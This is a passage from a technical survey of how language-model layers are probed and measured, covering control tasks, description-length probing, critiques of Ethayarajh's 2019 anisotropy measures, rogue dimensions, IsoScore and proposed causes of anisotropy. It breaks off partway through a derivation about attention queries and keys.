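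On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and reduced accuracy very little.

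Selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second and top layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. A final layer could score lower for the same reason, because word identity is harder to read from it rather than because the probed property is gone.

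Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In a control task the word always has the same tag, so the best model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was the least selective when measured with control tasks, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. It questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning random labels, since pretrained vectors can help the probe recognise the words.

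The problem is acute for Li and Subramani's lexeme task, where recognising the word is most of the real task as well. In Llama 3.1 8B's final layer, the linear probe's selectivity was only 11.7 points for lexemes but 49.7 for inflection. Averaged over the 16 next-token models, the nonlinear probe's lexeme selectivity was 4.4 points below the linear probe's at 50% depth and 4.1 points below at the final layer. By this measure, too, the nonlinear probe's advantage didn't grow near the final layer.

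A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have relied on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

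### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In the online version, the sender transmits a first batch of $t_1$ labels without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

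$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in batch } i+1),$$

where $S$ is the number of batches and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $i$ of them.

Suppose there are two classes and two batches of 100 labels. Encoding the first batch takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label in the second batch a probability of 0.9, encoding that batch takes 15 bits, but at a probability of 0.7 it takes 51. A layer from which a probe learns quickly therefore gets a shorter code, even if a probe on another layer would become as accurate with more data. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer code, because memorising one batch does little to help it predict the labels of new words in the next.

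Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same tagging tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The codelengths are for the online code, over about 950,000 words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
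| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

On the first layer, the probe was nearly as accurate on random tags as on real ones, but encoding the random tags took more than five times as many bits. On real tags, the probe was only 0.2 points less accurate on the top layer than on the first, but its code was 20% longer. The top layer still contained the information, but the probe needed more effort to extract it. The top layer scores better on selectivity and the first scores better on description length, because selectivity is higher when a layer makes words hard to memorise, while the code length of the real tags depends only on how easily the probe learns them.

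Voita and Titov show that the average number of bits saved can't exceed the mutual information between vectors and labels. A short code therefore proves that the information is present, but a long code doesn't prove that it is absent. The same holds for success and failure with any probe.

### Loss in practice

Strict loss of information is almost impossible in a next-token model, so the useful question is whether a realistic probe with a realistic amount of data can recover the property. By that standard, BERT's late layers seem to lose word identity, at least when the probe is a network with 64 hidden units. ELMo's top layer is a clearer case of information changing form, because probing it gives nearly equal accuracy but requires a longer code. Morris and colleagues' reconstructions show that a final state can hold much more about a prompt than a linear probe could extract from a few hundred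 examples, but the researchers didn't compare the final state with a middle layer.

None of these studies measured how much of the sentiment gap in recent language models comes from lost information and how much from information that is harder to read linearly. Odonnat and colleagues trained only linear probes, and on very few texts, so their scores can't separate the two. A study could do so by training linear probes and increasingly wide networks on the same reviews at 60% depth and at the last layer, with standardised inputs and growing amounts of data. If the wide networks closed the gap between the layers, the last layer would hold the sentiment in a less linear form. If more data closed it even for linear probes, the sentiment would be linearly readable there but would take more examples to learn. If neither closed the gap, the missing information would be lost for practical purposes.

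## What did Ethayarajh measure in 2019, and does it hold up?

The other common explanation for the final layer's weaker scores is anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's vectors to crowd into a narrow range of directions. The best-known evidence comes from Ethayarajh (2019), who measured angles between raw vectors in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* but trained no linear probes. The study is therefore evidence about comparing vectors by cosine similarity, and it doesn't show that final layers probe badly.

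Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish between comparing raw vectors and testing probes. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) write that researchers first saw anisotropy as a defect partly because it "complicates probing and linear separation". One of the two papers they cite for this claim is *All Bark and No Bite* by Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), which, like Ethayarajh's paper, compared raw vectors and trained no probes.

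### Three measures and a baseline

Ethayarajh wanted to know how much a word's vector depends on its context. A summary on the Stanford AI Lab website gives the example of "mouse". BERT might have one vector for the rodent and another for the computer device, or a different vector for every sentence.

The study covered ELMo, the 12-layer BERT and the 12-layer GPT-2, including each model's input layer for comparison. The sentences came from the SemEval similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which many words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

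Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be one layer's vectors for the $n$ occurrences of a word $w$. The word's self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of occurrences:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(x_j, x_k).$$

It equals 1 if the layer gives the word the same vector everywhere. Intra-sentence similarity compares the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ of the words in a sentence $s$ with their mean $\bar v$:

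$$\text{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \cos(\bar v, v_i).$$

The last measure, maximum explainable variance, comes from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix whose columns are $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Each squared singular value is the sum of the vectors' squared components along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If MEV is 1, the vectors for all the occurrences lie on a single line, so one fixed vector could replace them up to scale. Older word embeddings such as GloVe use one fixed, or static, vector for each word.

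These numbers mean little without knowing how similar unrelated words are at the same layer. For the two cosine measures, Ethayarajh therefore computed the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts,

$$\text{Baseline} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,[\cos(x, y)],$$

and subtracted it. The estimates used 1,000 random word vectors. For MEV, the baseline was the same ratio computed on random words.

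Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If random words have an average cosine of 0, the adjusted value is also 0.95, and context barely affects the word's vector. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the adjusted value is −0.04, so two occurrences of the word are less alike than two unrelated words, which indicates a strong effect of context.

The random-word baseline became the field's usual measure of anisotropy. It would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) computes, for comparison, the cosines between random vectors from an isotropic normal distribution. These cosines vary widely in 16 dimensions, but in 768, the vector size of BERT and GPT-2, their standard deviation is only about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. An average cosine of 0.4 is therefore much larger than chance would produce.

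### Cosines rise towards the top

Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, was close to isotropic. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic in the other models too, but BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than its second-to-last.

Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. Ethayarajh concluded that representations are more context-specific in upper layers, which would help those layers predict the next word, and almost maximally context-specific in GPT-2's last layer. "The", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they have few distinct meanings. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seemed to affect its self-similarity more than its number of meanings did.

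The adjustment limits what we can conclude about GPT-2, because a value near zero in its last layer is partly a result of subtracting the baseline. Self-similarity can't exceed 1, so the adjusted value can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0.99, every word must score 0.01 or less, however little its context affects it.

Intra-sentence similarity has a different problem. After adjustment, it was above 0.20 in all but one layer of ELMo and BERT but close to 0 in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh took this as a difference in how the models use context. But the measure compares each word with a mean that includes the word itself, while the baseline compares separate words. For $m$ unit vectors whose pairwise cosines all equal $c$, the cosine with the mean is

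$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{m}}.$$

If ten unrelated words have a pairwise cosine of $c = 0.4$, their cosine with their mean is 0.68, which is 0.28 above the baseline. At $c = 0.99$, the excess is less than 0.01. Much of the contrast between BERT and GPT-2's last layer could therefore arise because the measure compares words with their mean, while the baseline compares words with each other.

### One vector per word

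Ethayarajh also reduced the vectors for each word's occurrences to a single vector, their first principal component, and tested these single vectors on nine standard benchmarks for static embeddings. The table shows four of them. SimLex999 and WS353 compare similarities between word vectors with human ratings, the Google test uses analogies, and BLESS requires sorting words into categories.

| Source of the vectors | SimLex999 | WS353 | Google analogies | BLESS |
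|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.170 | 0.410 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 0.215 | 0.272 | 0.130 | 0.395 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.365 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.175 | 0.370 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.184 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.052 | 0.220 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.020 | 0.225 |

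*Higher is better.*

BERT's first layer beat its last on all nine benchmarks. This is the closest the study comes to ranking layers by usefulness, but the test discards the context that the upper layers add, while a probe for part of speech needs the vector of one particular occurrence. The test also uses the vectors without a trained classifier, so it has no way to learn which coordinates to ignore, as a probe can.

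### The explained-variance figures

According to the study's abstract, a static embedding explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, on average, in every layer of all three models. This figure has the baseline subtracted. The raw average was also below 5% in all layers of BERT and ELMo, but about 30% in GPT-2's layers 2 to 11. These raw values are hard to reconcile with the formula printed in the paper.

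Take $n$ vectors of length 1 whose average pairwise cosine is $c$, and let $\mu$ be their mean. Its squared length is

$$\lVert \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{n + n(n-1)c}{n^2} = c + \frac{1-c}{n} \ge c \quad \text{for } c \le 1.$$

The vectors' components along the direction of $\mu$ average $\lVert\mu\rVert$, so the squares of those components average at least $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. The first singular direction captures at least as much squared length as any other direction, including this one. Since the vectors have length 1, it follows that

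$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge \lVert \mu \rVert^2 \ge c.$$

If random words in some layer have an average cosine of 0.4, the first direction must account for at least 40% of their squared length. That share should be higher for occurrences of the same word, which are usually more alike.

Real vectors differ in length, but measurements on BERT lead to a similar number. Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, found that the mean of BERT's last-layer vectors and their first principal component have an absolute cosine of about 0.999. They appear to have subtracted the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector, rather than subtracting the mean vector from the whole collection, so the mean vector remained in the data. They estimate an average dot product of 0.1100 between two different tokens and an average squared length of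 0.2857, both divided by the number of dimensions. For a long list of tokens, the first principal component would then carry about 39% of the squared length, nearly eight times the 5% limit.

Subtracting the word's mean vector first could explain the low figures. Many definitions of principal components include this step, but the printed formula doesn't. With centring, a low MEV wouldn't be evidence that static vectors are poor substitutes. For example, a word's vector might always have 10 in one coordinate and 1 or −1 in just one of 20 others, with every combination equally common. Without centring, the first direction accounts for $100/101$, or 99%, of the squared length. Centring removes the constant 10 and leaves the variance equally divided among the 20 other directions, so MEV is 5%, even though the static vector $(10, 0, \dots, 0)$ would be an excellent replacement for every occurrence.

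Later work hasn't settled the question. Timkey and van Schijndel replicated the two cosine measures but not MEV. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) used the same ratio in *The Shape of Learning* and said they centred the data, but this applies only to their own measurements. Until someone reruns the original calculation with and without centring, the 5% figure is weak support for any claim about the last layer.

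### A few coordinates dominate the cosine

The average cosines hold up better. Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed them from 500,000 token pairs from Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's average fell from 0.63 at layer 1 to 0.46 at layer 8, then rose to 0.89 at layer 12. BERT's was 0.51 at layer 11 and 0.37 at layer 12, which confirms the drop at the end. Exact agreement was unlikely because the corpus and input lengths differed from the original study's.

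Neither paper specifies whether GPT-2's last vectors were taken before or after the final normalisation. If they were taken after it, some of the jump between layers 11 and 12 may come from the normalisation's learned scale, which can enlarge some coordinates relative to others. This ambiguity doesn't arise for BERT, which normalises at the end of every block.

The replication also showed where the high cosines come from. A cosine is a sum over coordinates,

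$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

so Timkey and van Schijndel could average each term over all pairs and see how much every coordinate contributes. If all directions in GPT-2's space were equally crowded, each of its 768 coordinates would supply about 0.13% of the total. In the last layer, one coordinate supplied 76% and the top three supplied 97%.

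They call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 model trained to predict tokens in varying orders, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A coordinate of 180 adds 32,400 to a vector's squared length, while the other 767 together would add only about 455. A narrow cone of this kind lies along one axis and is weak evidence about the rest of the space.

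A high average cosine alone wouldn't make cosine useless. A coordinate that was large but the same for every token would push all the cosines towards 1, but the remaining coordinates would still determine which pairs are more alike than others. To test whether this was happening, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates that contributed most to the average and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates account for.

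| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | $r^2$ without that coordinate | $r^2$ without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
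| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11, the similarity between two tokens depends almost entirely on one coordinate. The other 767 account for less than 5% of the variation in similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, removing one coordinate preserves most of the similarity ranking, but removing three does not.

These coordinates affect the models' predictions much less than they affect cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates in the last four layers to zero and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. A large coordinate can have little influence on predictions if the output stage gives it little weight, or if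 it raises all the logits by a similar amount.

The replication also undermines the finding about context. With all coordinates included, two occurrences of a word in GPT-2's late layers were no more alike than two random words, much as in the original study. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random tokens throughout. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports a similar increase in self-similarity after clipping outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

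Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that word identity survives in all layers. Li and Subramani's probes support only a weaker claim, because they predicted a word's dictionary form less accurately towards the end of BERT. The probes' task was harder, since it required distinguishing each word from all the others, including near-synonyms. Self-similarity above the baseline requires only that a word's occurrences resemble each other more than random words do.

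### Standardising before taking cosines

Standardisation, which Tsatsos used before training probes, keeps all the coordinates without letting a few dominate. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and both steps matter. For example, four reviews might have a first coordinate that carries the sentiment and a second that is a rogue dimension unrelated to it.

| Review | Raw vector | Mean subtracted | Standardised |
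|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | (1, 90) | (1, −10) | (1, −1) |
| B, positive | (1, 110) | (1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| C, negative | (−1, 90) | (−1, −10) | (−1, −1) |
| D, negative | (−1, 110) | (−1, 10) | (−1, 1) |

The raw cosines are all above 0.999. Subtracting the mean spreads them out, but they don't match the sentiment. The two positive reviews, A and B, have a cosine of −0.98, while A and C, which have opposite sentiment, have a cosine of 0.98. This happens because the rogue coordinate still varies ten times as much as the other one and dominates every cosine. After standardisation, both pairs have a cosine of 0, because the two coordinates now count equally. Standardisation doesn't identify which coordinate carries the sentiment, which only a trained probe can learn.

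Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this helps in practice by comparing cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and tried four corrections. Standardisation worked best, improving the match with human ratings in all layers except BERT's early ones. Subtracting only the mean helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. Subtracting the mean and the top seven principal components left the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa with poor scores. Comparing the coordinates' ranks instead of their values helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

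With standardised vectors, the late layers matched human judgments as well as the middle layers did, and sometimes better. This is directly relevant to Ethayarajh's benchmark results, because SimLex999 and a version of WS353 were among the four datasets and both studies reduced each word to one vector. Rogue dimensions, rather than a loss of word meaning, probably explain much of the late layers' poor performance on those benchmarks.

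Timkey and van Schijndel also suggest that their result casts doubt on earlier claims about task-specific final layers, including those of Liu and colleagues. The evidence for this is weaker, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what is specific to one context, while Liu and colleagues' probes had to label individual words in individual sentences. The last layer could preserve a word's general meaning while making its grammatical role in a particular sentence harder for a probe to detect.

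### Clusters within the cone

A single average can also hide structure within the space. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues accept that the vectors as a whole are strongly anisotropic but argue that isotropy exists at a smaller scale. They identify isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them.

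Both claims can hold if the vectors form two clusters on the same side of the origin. Every vector then shares a large component pointing towards the clusters, so random pairs have high cosines. But each vector may point in any direction relative to the centre of its own cluster. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) tested methods for making transformer vectors more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. It presents this as support for the idea that local isotropy is enough.

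Anyone testing for local isotropy has to choose the measure carefully, because subtracting a cluster's mean can by itself produce an average cosine near zero. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives a short proof. If $K$ centred vectors add up to zero, the squared length of their sum is zero too:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k \tilde v_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert \tilde v_k \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \tilde v_j \cdot \tilde v_k.$$

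If $K$ centred vectors all have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however the vectors are arranged. For 1,000 vectors that is about −0.001. The average would be the same even if half of them pointed one way and half the opposite way, forming a line. Evidence of local isotropy therefore has to include how the variance is distributed over directions.

Strict isotropy also isn't always desirable. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue mathematically that tight, well-separated clusters conflict with an even spread of variance, so vectors can be anisotropic because they are well clustered.

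### Measuring variance instead of angles

The most direct criticism of average cosine comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues in *IsoScore* (2021). They define a cloud of vectors as isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, wherever the cloud is centred. Average cosine doesn't measure this, because it also depends on the cloud's centre. If a cloud centred at the origin has a variance of 1 in every direction, adding 100 to every coordinate raises its average cosine from 0 to almost 1 without changing its shape. Rudman and colleagues found coordinate means from −32 to 198 in GPT-2.

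Their alternative, also called IsoScore, starts from the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along the cloud's principal directions. The algorithm has seven steps, but its formula simplifies to

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{IsoScore} = \frac{k-1}{d-1},$$

where $k$ is an effective number of dimensions. Two directions with equal variance give $k = 2$, and variances of 3 and 1 give $k = 1.6$. The score is 1 for a round cloud and 0 for a line.

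Rudman and colleagues applied the score to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Every score was below 0.18, which corresponds to fewer than 140 effective dimensions out of 768, and the scores for GPT and GPT-2 were close to zero. By this measure, the models use their space even less evenly than earlier studies had suggested. But the scores didn't fall significantly from the early layers to the late ones.

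They also report lower average cosines than earlier studies and suggest that those studies sampled too few pairs, as few as 1,000 compared with their own 250,000. That explanation is doubtful because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel still obtained an average cosine of 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer with 500,000 pairs. Differences in the text or in how the researchers extracted the vectors seem more likely causes.

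The cloud's position doesn't affect IsoScore, but rogue dimensions can still lower it. If 768 coordinates are uncorrelated, and one has a variance of 1,000 while the rest have a variance of 1, $k$ is only about 3. Standardising the coordinates raises it to 768 without adding or removing any information. A low score can therefore mean that the vectors occupy few dimensions, or only that one coordinate has a much larger scale than the rest.

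### Is the last layer the most anisotropic?

Whether Ethayarajh's result holds up depends on how anisotropy is measured. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the mean and computed the share of variance along the first principal component. This share was highest in the middle layers of next-token models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and Pythia, but stayed fairly level across the layers of BERT-type models.

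*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) keeps the mean and compares it with the spread. It averages each vocabulary token's vectors over many contexts, then divides the typical distance of these averages from their common centre by the centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2, this ratio was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last layer. In Google's Gemma-2, it began above 1 and fell to 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers.

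We can convert such a ratio $\rho$ into an approximate cosine. If each vector is a shared mean plus an unrelated deviation $\rho$ times as long, two vectors have a cosine of about $1/(1+\rho^2)$. GPT-2's ratios correspond to cosines of 0.61 and 0.92, close to what Ethayarajh found in 2019. The same formula gives about 0.7 for Gemma-2's deeper layers, with no sharp rise at the end.

| Measure | Does a shift of all vectors change it? | Pattern across layers |
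|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Yes | GPT-2: highest in the last layer. BERT: highest in the second-to-last |
| Spread relative to the centre's distance from the origin | Yes | GPT-2: last layer most off-centre. Gemma-2: fairly level in the deeper layers |
| Strongest direction's share of the variance, after centring | No | Next-token models: highest in the middle. BERT-type models: fairly level |
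| IsoScore | No | GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT: no significant fall with depth |

GPT-2's last layer stands out mainly on measures that change when the same vector is added to every representation. Such a shift affects readouts based on cosine similarity, but a linear probe can compensate for it by adjusting its offset $b$.

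## Where does anisotropy come from?

The output objective might cause both specialisation and anisotropy. If so, the two explanations for the final layer's weaker probe scores would be a single explanation. If anisotropy has other causes, a layer could be anisotropic without being specialised, or the reverse.

Researchers have proposed several causes, but they don't all study the same vectors. Some measure the rows of the unembedding matrix, which are the same for every text, while others measure the hidden states, which a probe reads. The two are easy to confuse when a model uses weight tying, where the same matrix holds the input embeddings and the unembedding weights.

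### Rare tokens drift together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a transformer to translate English into German and found that nearly all pairs of rows in its tied matrix had a positive cosine. They traced this to the way softmax training treats rare tokens. With $s$, $p$ and $y$ again standing for the normalised final state, the predicted probabilities and the label, the gradient for token $v$'s row $w_v$ is

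$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\, s.$$

Gradient descent moves the correct token's row towards the state and every other row away from it, in proportion to the predicted probability of that row's token. Suppose a token occurs once in a million positions, and an untrained model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives it a probability of 1/50,000 at every position. Over a million positions, its row moves about one full step towards a state and the equivalent of 20 full steps away from states. Other rare tokens' rows move away from almost the same states by about the same amounts, so all these rows drift in nearly the same direction.

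These steps add up only if the states have a direction in common. Gao and colleagues prove that the row of a token that never occurs will grow without limit if some direction has a negative dot product with every final state. Layer normalisation almost guarantees such a direction. Before the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, a normalised vector's coordinates add up to zero, so afterwards every state satisfies

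$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\gamma_i} = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

Unless the right-hand side is zero, all the states lie on one flat surface that doesn't pass through the origin. But the surface may be very close to the origin, so even nearly isotropic states can meet the condition. The argument also doesn't apply to RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

This theory assumes that the final states share a direction and explains why the rare tokens' rows gather on the opposite side. It therefore explains the anisotropy of the matrix, but not of the hidden states.

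### How Adam moves the average row

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) found that most of the embedding matrix's anisotropy arises because the average row is shifted away from the origin. Once they subtracted the average from each row, the rows were almost isotropic. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) builds on this work.

The gradient alone can't cause this shift. The probabilities and the labels each add up to one, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the correct token's row moves towards a state exactly as much as the other rows together move away from it, so the average row stays where it started.

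Developers usually train large language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's second moment, a running average of squared gradients, was roughly proportional to a token's frequency.

Suppose the correct token is a common one with a predicted probability of 0.9, and ten rare tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. The correct token's row moves by $+0.1s$ and each rare row by $-0.01s$, so the moves sum to zero. If the rare tokens are 100 times less frequent, Adam makes their steps about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times larger relative to the common token's. Each rare row then moves by $-0.1s$, and the moves sum to $-0.9s$. The average row is therefore no longer fixed, though it doesn't move the same way at every step, because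 Adam also enlarges a rare token's step towards the state when that token is the correct one.

To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models, one with standard Adam and one with Coupled Adam, which averages the second moment over the vocabulary so that all rows get the same scaling. The relative shift in the table is the length of the average row divided by the average length of the rows. Its square is roughly the average cosine between rows.

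| Model size and training data | Optimiser | Relative shift | Match with human word similarity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | Adam | 0.82 | 5 | 3.03 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 57 | 2.97 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 55 | 2.257 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 66 | 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 54 | 2.131 |
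| | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 67 | 2.129 |

*The match is the correlation between the rows' cosines and human ratings, out of 100.*

Plain gradient descent with momentum also kept the shift near zero, as the theory predicts. The shift that remained in the larger models may come from weight tying, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect. A tied matrix also receives gradients from its use as the input table, and those don't have to add up to zero.

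### From the matrix to the hidden states

In these experiments, the average row's position made little difference to the loss. Adding the same vector $\mu$ to every row raises every logit by $\mu \cdot s$, and softmax ignores a change that is equal for all tokens. The gradient for the final state doesn't change either:

$$\sum_v (p_v - y_v)(w_v + \mu) = \sum_v (p_v - y_v)\, w_v.$$

A shifted unembedding matrix therefore doesn't push the final states into a cone. With tied weights, though, the shift can reach the hidden states through the input, because every token's input vector contains $\mu$. That would make vectors more alike from the first layer onward, with no special effect on the last layer.

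*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer et al., 2026) compared the effective rank of the matrix with that of the final states in 108 small models, which had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Effective rank measures how evenly a set of vectors is spread across its directions. The matrix's effective rank depended strongly on batch size and weight decay. The final states' effective rank varied little and had little correlation with the matrix's, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

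*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to Pythia's untied weights. But untied weights don't prevent every kind of anisotropy. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the mean and tracked the share of the variance along the strongest direction while Bloom-3B (tied weights) and Pythia-2.8B (untied weights) trained. In both models, the share grew and then levelled off.

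### Directions that training amplifies

Bernas and colleagues propose a mechanism that could affect every layer. They assume that the vectors for similar content lie near a curved surface. Moving a small distance $t$ along the surface departs from its tangent plane by about $t^2$. The gradient of a weight matrix is proportional to the layer's input, so updates along the surface are of order $t$ and updates perpendicular to it are of order $t^2$. If $t$ is 0.1, the updates along the surface are about ten times larger. Each update makes the layer respond more strongly to directions along the surface, which strengthens the next update in those directions.

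Frequent tokens should show this effect most, because their vectors stay closest to their centres. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens did vary less between training checkpoints, and the correlation between log-frequency and distance from the centre was about −0.5. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, which was trained with a masked objective on a more even mix of languages.

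Bernas and colleagues then estimated the surface's directions in ten models from activations early in training. They compared the squared gradient along these directions with that along an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the input to OLMo-1B's last block, the ratio was 66 early in training and 27 late in training. In EuroBERT-610m, it fell from about 21 to 1.6. The effects were usually strongest in the early and middle layers, while the training objective could reshape the final layers more.

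The large ratios in this comparison are weaker evidence than they appear, because Bernas and colleagues chose the surface's directions to be those in which the inputs varied most, and gradients tend to be larger along such directions in any linear layer. The results are still good evidence that training reinforces existing anisotropy, but they don't explain where it begins.

### Self-attention

Models without a large vocabulary can also be anisotropic, which suggests that rare tokens are not the only cause. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested models that read characters or bytes. All had a high average cosine similarity between hidden states in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the rest. They also tested speech models, in which the average was at least 0.2 in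 every layer.

Among the image models, most convolutional networks, which don't rely on self-attention, were close to isotropic, but so were two of the transformers, ViT and MiT. Self-attention therefore can't be enough to cause strong anisotropy.

Godey and colleagues suggest that anisotropy helps attention focus on a few tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for each position and a key vector for each token it can attend to, then applies softmax to their scaled dot products. When the researchers added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained BERT block, attention became more concentrated. In checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and average key became aligned, in the same or opposite directions, as attention sharpened. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations and don't establish a cause.

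The alignment of the averages can't itself be what sharpens attention in BERT. Write each query as the average query plus a deviation, $\bar q + a_i$, and each key as $\bar k + b_j$. Their dot product is

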